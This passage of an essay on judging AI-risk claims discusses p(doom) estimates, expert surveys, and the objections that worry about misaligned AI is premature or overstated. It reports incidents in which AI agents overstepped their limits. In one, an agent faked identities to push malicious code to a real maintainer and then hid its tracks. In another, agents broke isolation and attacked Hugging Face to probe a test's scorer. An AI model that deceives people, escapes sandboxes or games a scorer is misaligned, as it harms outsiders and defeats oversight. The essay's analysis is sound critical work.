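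Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. They admit that other biases might push estimates down, but leave those out because, they say, the burden of proof is on people who use high estimates to argue for restricting others' freedom. When they reposted the essay in 2026, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that they weren't accusing forecasters of intending to mislead and didn't object to forecasting in general.

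The usual reply is that acting without an estimate still involves a judgement about the risk. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the original essay that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, one reader asked in the comments how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk at all. A legislator who votes against a safety rule doesn't need a numerical estimate of the risk, but the vote makes sense only if the risk is low, the rule wouldn't work, or the rule would do too much harm in other ways.

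Some invented figures show when the number matters. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and price the catastrophe at $100 trillion, which is less than one year of the world's output. The rule pays for itself if

yearly risk × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion,

that is, if the risk is above 0.1% a year. At Hubinger's 1.05% it easily passes. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 0.005% a year, and at that level it fails badly. A legislator deciding on this rule would have to choose between two numbers that nobody can verify. But a rule that cost $100 million and had the same effect would pass on either estimate.

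This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. It also shows a limit of that advice. An expensive measure may be worth taking only if the risk is high, and refusing to estimate the risk then amounts to rejecting the measure. This sort of calculation also creates a problem for advocates. If they count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever live, the calculation justifies almost any cost at almost any probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor rightly compare to Pascal's wager. The assumption that the rule cuts the risk by a tenth is also a guess, and may be a worse one than the probability.

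Cosmos Institute goes further and calls p(doom) "not even wrong", because no outcome could refute it. If someone says 30% and nothing happens, their estimate had already given that outcome a 70% chance. A single forecast of a 30% chance of rain can't be refuted either, but people can judge weather forecasters by how often it rained on the many days they said 30%. There is no such record for p(doom), and a speaker can reasonably say so when quoting an estimate. They could say, "A senior researcher at Anthropic thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. That is his judgement, not a measurement, and other forecasters have put it far lower." This takes about ten seconds and corrects the most common misunderstanding.

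### Surveys, signatures and expertise

Surveying many experts avoids relying on whoever posts the most striking number, but the wording and the choice of summary statistic affect the result, as they do in polls of the public. In the best-known survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned thousands of AI researchers. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* gives the median probability of doom as 5 to 10%, depending on the wording, and the average as 15 to 20%. Cosmos Institute gives an average of about 14%.

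All of these can be right. An average is sensitive to a few very high answers. If nine researchers say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the average is 14%. Wording can also double an expert median, which makes it a rough guide at best. When Grace and colleagues asked about future AI advances causing human extinction, or an equally severe and permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When they asked other researchers about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine, much as a vivid story does for the public.

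Such surveys are still good evidence that concern about catastrophe is common among AI researchers, but weaker evidence of how common it is, because researchers who worry about the subject may be more likely to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor add that averaging many guesses doesn't help if the people guessing share biases.

A list of signatories is harder to interpret because it leaves out the people who declined. Lichtenberg reports that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. This disproves the claim that only outsiders worry, but it doesn't show what share of employees agree or how likely they think a catastrophe is. The signatures also aren't 1,100 separate judgements, since some people sign because colleagues they respect have signed. If enough people do this, the list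 is better evidence of what the first signatories think than of what the last ones think. A list is better evidence if the statement is specific, the signatories know the subject, and they risk something by signing. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. An anonymous staff survey could check that, and would be more useful than another letter.

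Critics also ask what these people are experts in. Prospect reports that Emily Bender thinks journalists trust industry insiders too readily and wants many kinds of expertise in the debate. Someone can know how to train a language model without knowing how an economy, an army or a parliament would react to it. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly says that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it happening.

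The objection is much stronger against some parts of a warning than others. Hubinger's job is to work out how to align AI systems, so he is very well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He says it has none, which was also awkward for an employee to admit. His 10% estimate depends on much more, including whether governments would step in, whether a hostile system could make a virus that works, and how quickly people would notice. A biologist or a former defence official may know more about each of those than he does. The admission was therefore better evidence than the estimate, but most of the coverage led with the estimate.

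Bender's point also applies to the critics, since an expert on the social effects of technology has no special knowledge of whether a future system would resist correction. Insiders do see new models first, but Axios concedes that warnings this vague are "impossible to validate or appraise". Newport has argued in *The New York Times* that much of the apocalyptic talk reflects the culture of the rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky, rather than anything its members have seen at work. If he is right, agreement among ten researchers from that community is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who reached the same view separately. But Singal is right that the group's oddness is no reason to discount its claims.

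### Missed dates

Forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong. In the 1950s, some of the field's founders expected machines to think like humans within a couple of decades, but it took until 1997 for a computer to beat the world champion at just one game, chess. Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself out of control. Other forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Hinton used to think that general AI was decades away, but shortened his estimate in 2023.

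The higher the probability of catastrophe a forecaster gave, the more a decade without one should count against them. Suppose a listener in 2026 finds Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% equally believable. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 0.999 and Hubinger gave it 0.9. The listener should now put the chance that the sceptic was right at 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.9), or about 53%, barely up from 50%. If the other forecaster had said 95% instead of 10%, the same calculation would give the sceptic about 95%. So people who announce near-certain doom by a date lose nearly all their credibility if the date passes safely, while someone who says 10% loses very little.

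The public is unlikely to do this sum. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and in 2031 his critics will probably remember this as a prediction that it would. Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms sometimes do harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. But *Crying Wolf* (1998), by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, studied coastal residents who faced two hurricanes in one summer, and found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had made them less willing to leave for the second. Both studies cover warnings that agencies issue routinely and that prove right or wrong within days. Nobody seems to have tested what happens after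 a warning about AI that takes ten years to prove right or wrong.

Speakers can protect themselves by separating claims about when something will happen from claims about how it would happen. Marcus, for example, said that Coxon's post exaggerated what AI would do any time soon, but he found its account of how the two companies think plausible and disturbing. Speakers can also make predictions that listeners can check within a year or two, such as whether the next models will still break the rules of a test.

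### Reporting a test result

Test results don't have p(doom)'s main weakness, because they are based on counts, but they are still easy to misreport. A good example is the *Incident Report* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026.

AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an AI agent must solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. To find the limits of what the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within an hour.

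AISI then found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

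The rate depends on what goes into it:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Some runs contained several actions, so dividing 19 by 122 to get 16% doesn't give the share of runs that went wrong. The overall 8% combines models with different rates. The 21% for Mythos 5 is also uncertain. Even if its 43 runs had been independent, the 95% interval would go from about 11% to 35%, and they weren't fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

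Someone who wanted to frighten an audience might write:

> AI agents escaped from a British government lab and attacked real people in one test out of six.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape. The "one in six" figure comes from counting each action as a run, and few of the actions were attacks on a person. The sentence also doesn't mention that filters were missing, and it implies that every model behaved this way. The two cases are easy to confuse because the agents that hacked Hugging Face earlier in July did break out of their isolation.

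Someone who wanted to reassure the same audience might write:

> Researchers switched off an AI's safety filters and told it to hack, and it hacked.

This is close to what Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She has a point, since people chose the task and conditions. AISI also admits that it misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. But the task was to hack a simulated network, and nobody told the agent to deceive a stranger. In some runs the agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

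An accurate sentence is longer:

> AI agents went beyond the limits of a hacking test in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used the same model. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code, which he refused.

If there is room for a second sentence, it should add that AISI doesn't yet know how likely such behaviour is in other conditions, or how far the agent understood that the people were real. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog, calls the second point uncertain. This matters because an agent that thinks it is playing a game against invented characters is a different problem from one that knowingly deceives a person, though both would need fixing because the programmer was real either way.

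It is also unclear what the agents were told. AISI says it hadn't specifically told the agent to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating people. But OpenAI says that both of its agent's actions used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*. The two statements may be about different runs. Until this is clear, a careful writer shouldn't say that the agents disobeyed orders or that they had none.

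Experts who accept the same facts still disagree about which matter most. Mitchell worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this and still can't. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the common failure in this and similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents. The test is good evidence that an agent can pursue an assigned task by means nobody intended, but only slight evidence of resistance to correction. The agent covered its tracks when an outsider challenged it, but it didn't try to stop AISI from shutting it down.

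A reassuring result needs the same care. By October newer models had behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The models may have had better training, or they may have recognised the test. If they recognised it, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would behave outside a test, so anyone who reports that a model passed should also say whether it could tell it was being tested.

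## Judging the objection that it is too early to worry

The *prematurity objection* is the claim that it is too early to worry about misaligned AI or to do anything about it. Its best-known form came in February 2015 from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil", just as he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in hundreds of years a Mars colony might be so polluted that people were dying, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

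Ng repeated the comparison several times. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Fortune (2016) reports that he said at a conference in March 2016 that he had no objection to other people starting a committee to study killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it".

Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, thought the danger might be nearer than that. If there were any risk of an AI apocalypse, he wrote, "it wouldn't be for another few decades in the future". Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this was probably right and people like him and Bostrom had been saying so all along. Russell also wrote in *Scientific American* that there were "probably decades in which to plan". LeCun and some of the people he disagreed with had roughly the same date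 in mind but disagreed about what to do in the meantime.

A distant date is therefore not enough to support the objection. People who make it rely on some combination of four premises:

- The dangerous systems are far off.
- Nobody can do useful work on them until their design is known.
- There will be a clear warning before they arrive.
- Engineers will fix faults as they appear, as they did with earlier technologies.

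Few people hold all four premises, and each affects the case for waiting differently. If useful work is possible now and takes a long time, a distant date doesn't make it safe to wait. A warning helps only if it comes early enough to act on. If engineers can fix every fault as it appears, there is little need to prepare even for a danger that is close. Some critics, including LeCun, also doubt that AI would ever develop a drive to preserve itself, but that is a reason to think the danger is unreal at any date.

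### How far off the danger is

Ng had good reasons for his estimate in 2015. Almost all AI revenue came from systems trained on examples that people had labelled, so progress depended on the supply of labels. Translation programs were trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Yoshua Bengio held a similar view at the time, telling Will Knight of *MIT Technology Review* that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress" in AI. Ng's remark that researchers saw no path to sentience was less relevant, because a system doesn't have to be sentient to pursue the wrong goal.

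Andrew Ng's estimate has since fallen from centuries to decades. In 2015 he thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. In January 2019 he gave the same range for general intelligence, according to Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers*. By September 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he told an audience in Taiwan that general AI was probably decades away and that AI smarter than any person might appear within their lifetimes, as World Journal's *Google大腦之父吳恩達：AI導致人類滅絕的風險被誇大* reports. He was reasonable to change his mind, since the evidence had changed. But if an expert's estimate can fall that far in under five years, nobody should have relied on the first one when deciding whether to prepare. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun also said that people in the field, including him, "have been surprised" by how well large language models work.

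*There's no fire alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky, tries to explain why breakthroughs surprise even the people working on them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks that researchers who say "fifty years" in such cases mostly mean "I don't see how to do it", and that they feel this just as strongly two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. People outside the leading project know even less about how close a breakthrough is.

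These examples should reduce confidence in long estimates, but they don't show that the danger is near. Yudkowsky picked them because they were surprises, and he concedes that people were also saying "fifty years" sixty years earlier. AI's founders made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. Russell points out that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. But it took another nine years to produce one, which gives some support to people who want to wait.

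Yudkowsky's better evidence is about how little thought goes into the estimates. At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that general AI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named the Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs scored 50 to 60%, and the panellist was confident that they wouldn't reach 80 or 90% within two years. Within months a program scored about 70%, and language models passed 90% in 2019, roughly when the two years ran out. The forecast was decent, but the panellist who made it had been far more hesitant about two years than the panel had been about decades.

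He also cites a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Others, chosen at random, were asked about every *task* and said 44 years. These answers are inconsistent, because a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yudkowsky blames social pressure to sound sober. One reader of the essay suggested a more mundane explanation: the first group had just given dates for several particular jobs and felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still. Either way, the researchers didn't have a settled view that the survey could measure.

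Forecasts from 2026 still differ widely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an interviewer in May that there was about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. In late July, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. LeCun says that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

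Some of this disagreement comes from the definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms very good professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, which is much more than Clark was talking about. These forecasts also aren't about danger, since a general AI system could be safe and a narrower one could be dangerous.

Even the slow forecasts give limited support to waiting. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of general AI by 2050 (80% times one half). People who want to wait because the danger is distant have to be confident that it won't arrive before protection could be ready, and a median date of 2050 doesn't justify that confidence. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

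### What five years of waiting costs

Whether it is safe to wait also depends on how long the protection takes to develop. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines that astronomers spot a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

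Delaying work on protection against a dangerous kind of AI can add substantial risk even if such a system is probably more than fifteen years away. As an invented example, suppose the protection takes ten years to develop, and the system has a 15% chance of arriving within ten years and a 25% chance of arriving within fifteen. Starting work now leaves a 15% chance that the system arrives before the protection is ready, and waiting five years to start raises that chance to 25%.

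This assumes that the first five years of work are as useful as the rest, which Ng denied. The table shows what happens if they aren't, assuming that the chance of arrival rises by 2 points a year between year 10 and year 15.

| Plan | Protection ready | Chance of being too late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start now, all the early work is useful | Year 10 | 15% |
| Start now, half of the first five years' work is useful | Year 12.5 | 20% |
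| Start now, none of the first five years' work is useful | Year 15 | 25% |
| Wait five years | Year 15 | 25% |
| Wait five years, then finish in six years with better tools | Year 11 | 17% |

If *u* is the share of the early work that proves useful, starting now makes protection ready 5*u* years sooner and cuts the chance of being late by 10*u* percentage points. When *u* is zero, both plans finish on the same day, so starting now achieves nothing, whatever the date of arrival. If the chances of arrival were 60% and 80% instead, fully useful early work would cut the chance of being late by 20 points.

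Changing the date has a weaker effect. If arrival were ten times less likely, at 1.5% and 2.5%, fully useful early work would still gain 1 percentage point, which could justify a modest research budget if the possible harm is large enough. Distance alone is a good reason to wait only if the danger is almost certainly further off than the lead time. Ng's "hundreds of years" would have been far enough, but his later estimate of decades may not be. The objection therefore depends more on the claim that early work is useless than on the claim that the danger is far off.

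The last row of the table is probably the best case for waiting. Researchers in five years may have faster computers, better theories and AI assistants, so they may do the same work in much less time. Waiting then adds only 2 points. But some parts of the work can't be hurried much, such as training researchers or getting companies in several countries to accept a standard.

A dangerous system might arrive before the protection and still do little harm, so waiting five years would add fewer than 10 points to the risk of disaster. If late protection led to disaster one time in three, and protection that was ready in time always worked, the increase would be about 3.3 points.

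### Whether early research helped

The asteroid comparison works well against someone who argues only that superintelligence is far off, but poorly against someone who says there is nothing useful to do yet. Astronomers could measure the asteroid's orbit and estimate its mass, and they already know the physics of pushing it off course. In 2015, AI researchers had nothing like this knowledge of a future superintelligence.

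Russell says that Ng's analogy works partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He offers a closer and more useful parallel, a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought about what people would breathe there. Passengers need air whatever the spacecraft's design, so engineers can start on that problem before the design is final. It is less obvious that AI has a problem of this kind, and the best evidence on that question is what happened to the early research.

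Yudkowsky listed three research agendas from 2014 to 2016 to show that there was work to do. The most practical was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. It described faults that researchers could already study in small systems, including *reward hacking*, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. The term is now standard, and developers test their models for this behavior.

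The clearest success came a year later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. One program learned to predict the answers, and the robot practised the movements that program rated highly. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later used the same method to turn language models, which only predict text, into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT.

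This useful research was done about five years before most people had heard of the systems it would be used on. But it doesn't completely refute Ng. He never opposed work on existing systems, which is what Christiano and colleagues were doing, and somebody might have invented the method anyway because it makes chatbots so much more pleasant to use. The method also had drawbacks. A system trained on people's approval can learn to flatter them, and the method helped create the commercial boom that has shortened many people's timelines.

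More theoretical research has had less effect so far. Soares's institute studied mathematical questions about ideal agents, such as how a perfectly rational machine should reason about itself and why it might let people correct it. Developers don't use the resulting theorems to train their models. In 2016 Russell's group showed that a machine unsure of what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off. That result is often cited, but the leading systems aren't built that way either. In January 2024 Soares's institute announced that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would concentrate on policy and communication. Its belief that too little time was left is nearly the opposite of Ng's view, but the announcement is still fair evidence that research can start early and achieve little.

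So a significant share of the early work, though far from all of it, proved useful. Work on existing systems mostly lasted better than work on hypothetical ones. Researchers now have much more to study, including agents that plan, use tools and sometimes break the rules of a test. This makes it much harder to argue that nobody knows how to start.

A version of the premise could still be right if language models are a dead end, as LeCun thinks. The dangerous systems would then have a different design, and much of what researchers learn about today's models might not apply to them. But other preparation depends less on the design. A company that learns to isolate a system during a test, monitor it and report accidents can probably use most of that knowledge on later systems.

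Yudkowsky also suggests a way to tell whether someone has thought about waiting or is just putting the problem off. If aliens were due to land in thirty years, a person who said there was nothing to do yet should have a schedule of what to start and when. It is fair to ask for a similar schedule from anyone who says work on AI should wait.

### Whether there will be a clear warning

One option is to wait for a warning sign before worrying. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, compared certain achievements in AI to the canaries that miners once carried, which collapsed from gas before the miners did. He expected ample time between these achievements and human-level AI. His argument has some force, because AI companies release a new model every few months, and weaker systems should make small mistakes before stronger ones make big ones. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum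 discussion, singles out the assumption that there will be ample time. If the gap is short, people need to start worrying before any of the warning signs appear.

Yudkowsky argues that people won't agree on what counts as a sign. He describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Five of eight groups of three ordinary students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. The students checked whether the others were alarmed, but everyone was trying to look calm.

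A fire alarm solves this problem because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky thinks there will be no such alarm for AI, because people can explain away each achievement. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, most observers learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. He concludes that people will argue about whether general AI is close until very near the end.

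*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* usefully distinguishes a fire alarm from a *warning shot*. A fire alarm would be a milestone that people had agreed meant general AI was near. A warning shot is an actual incident, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory.

OpenAI's agents did something very close to that example when they attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of how well they could hack. An investigation published in August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Amodei and Olah had described very similar reward hacking ten years earlier,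 so describing a fault in advance had not been enough to prevent it.

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, had only six days to investigate at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI also restricted them to the attack itself, so they couldn't examine how the agents had first broken out and moved through the company's own network. Their reports are therefore better evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face than of why the isolation failed.

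The incident partly supports the people who expect a warning, because it came before any catastrophe and many people understood it as a warning. Hiner, in *OpenAI's Hugging Face breach is a warning shot*, took it as a sign that safeguards aren't ready for models this powerful. By September the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace, which doesn't fit well with Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could raise the alarm without looking foolish.

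But the warning was slow and unclear. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Fortune reports that critics asked why OpenAI hadn't stopped the test after discovering the agents' message board. If the company did see the board and continued the test, the people best placed to act on a warning sign failed to do so. Experts also disagree about what the incident means, much as Yudkowsky predicted.

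If protection takes ten years, a warning in July 2026 is early enough only if the dangerous system arrives after July 2036. The warning would already be too late on the Metaculus forecast, but would probably come in time on the expert panel's slower one.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because they practised doing so as children. Companies and governments could prepare in a similar way by writing down now which test results or incidents would make them stop, and what they would do next. They would then have less to argue about when one occurred.

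### Whether engineers can fix faults as they appear

In October 2026 Ng compared AI to aviation, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). He said that "we can't control airplanes perfectly", but that engineers kept finding and fixing problems until they could control aircraft "pretty well". He thinks AI is in the middle of the same process and described what happened at Hugging Face as "engineering problems to be solved". He also credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents much more seriously afterwards.

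LeCun gave a harsher account in an interview with Fortune, reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He called the recent incidents "totally preventable" and blamed bad design and poor oversight. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in *sandboxes* (sealed environments for testing software) that were "leaky and horribly designed". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly called the attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management".

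They are right that a better sandbox would probably have prevented the attack, and that OpenAI is responsible for it. An ordinary security failure is also the simplest explanation of how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they attacked Hugging Face. A flaw in a sandbox does no harm if the program inside never looks for a way out. OpenAI had asked its agents to show that they could hack, but it hadn't asked them to attack another company to learn how the test was scored. If LeCun means that the attack followed from the task, he is describing a system that pursued its task in a way nobody intended, which is what people worried about alignment have warned of since Wiener.

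Ng says that nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, and that companies would like to be able to say "my rogue AI did it". This is a good argument for holding companies responsible, but it doesn't help an engineer predict what an AI system will do, because the system, unlike a hammer, can select its own actions.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best recent evidence for Ng's view. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but on 28 September Reuters relayed a report by *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had dropped the plan because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Testers found a fault and the product stayed off the market, which is how safety engineering is supposed to work. OpenAI also did more than talk about safety, since it gave something up by dropping the release.

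But the same episode shows that the fault was still there more than two months after the break-in. Engineers can fix a flawed sandbox quickly, but they don't yet have an equally reliable way to make a model stay within its limits when the sandbox fails. Shelving a model also prevents only the harm it could do after release, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Aviation improved by trial and error because crashes were impossible to miss, left wreckage to study, and killed at most a few hundred people each. After engineers corrected a design, thousands more flights showed whether the correction worked. AI developers have some of these advantages, since they keep detailed logs and can rerun a test. But they replace their models every few months with more capable ones, and a correction that works on one model may fail on the next. If a system ever became so capable that people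 lost control of it and couldn't regain it, nobody would be able to learn from the accident.

Ng gave another argument for optimism in his 2023 talk in Taiwan. According to World Journal, he said that people have plenty of experience controlling things more powerful than themselves. That is true of aircraft and power stations, but these don't plan, and trying to shut one down doesn't give it a reason to prevent the next attempt. The main question for people who think the danger is overstated is whether AI will ever plan and resist being shut down, and a good safety record with other machines doesn't answer it.

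Russell makes a simpler point in reply to Steven Pinker, who expects the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell says that such a culture, when it works, consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them. The same societies had the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If engineers are to fix faults in AI as they appear, some of them have to look for faults before an accident happens, which is the early work that Ng once thought unproductive.

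Ng no longer relies on the danger being far away. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that fears of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", as NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports. A few weeks later he called it ridiculous for a company to say it could wipe out humanity "because technology just doesn't work that way". If he is right, the danger won't become real in hundreds of years either. But he also said there is "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems". In 2015, asked about AI turning evil, he had said, "I don't know how to productively work on that." He now agrees that there is work to do on controlling AI and that engineers can start on it today.

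## Judging the objection that the danger is overstated

Critics who call the danger overstated, as Andrew Ng now does, have to say which part of the argument for catastrophe is wrong. The argument has four premises:

1. AI will exceed human ability in the ways that matter for gaining power, such as planning, hacking, science and persuasion.
2. The goals of such a system may not be the ones people intended.
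3. It could gain enough power to act on those goals whatever people want.
4. People could not correct it in time.

If all four are true, people lose control. Extinction needs one more step, because a system could take control and still leave people alive.

Steven Pinker dislikes the whole form of the argument. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people who make it keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". That is fair against anyone who treats the conclusion as nearly certain, since each added premise is another chance to be wrong. But it doesn't tell a listener which premise to reject, and the objections to particular premises would affect the danger in quite different ways:

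| Objection | What it attacks | What it does if it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence is many separate abilities | Premise 1 | Lowers the probability, because a system may lack an ability it needs |
| Knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment | Premises 1 and 3 | Delays the date |
| Only evolution produces a drive to dominate | Premise 2 | Removes the danger, but only if the danger depends on such a drive |
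| Developers can build in safeguards | Premises 2 and 4 | Lowers the probability |
| New technology spreads slowly | Premise 3 | Delays the date |
| Ordinary oversight and security keep people in control | Premise 4 | Lowers the probability |
| It is very hard to kill everyone | The step from losing control to extinction | Lowers the probability of extinction, but not of smaller catastrophes |

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

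On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most AI extinction scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser.

Pinker's first argument, which Alexander's open letter quotes, is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as "a quantity of power". They place it on a single scale that runs from animals through dull and clever people to an omniscient machine. Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

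Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that the same process will produce GPT-7, 8 and 9. He also reviews Pinker's past doubts. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, and Pinker doubted that larger models would do much better. A year later Pinker cited models' failure to infer that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models solved the trophy problem easily. Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

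Alexander's other evidence is that mental abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test usually do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander cites similar findings in rats, primates and birds, and a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. To show what he thinks is wrong with Pinker's argument, he cites *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 spoof which argues that no machine can be larger than a person because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is larger than a person, even though some things, such as snakes, are long without being tall.

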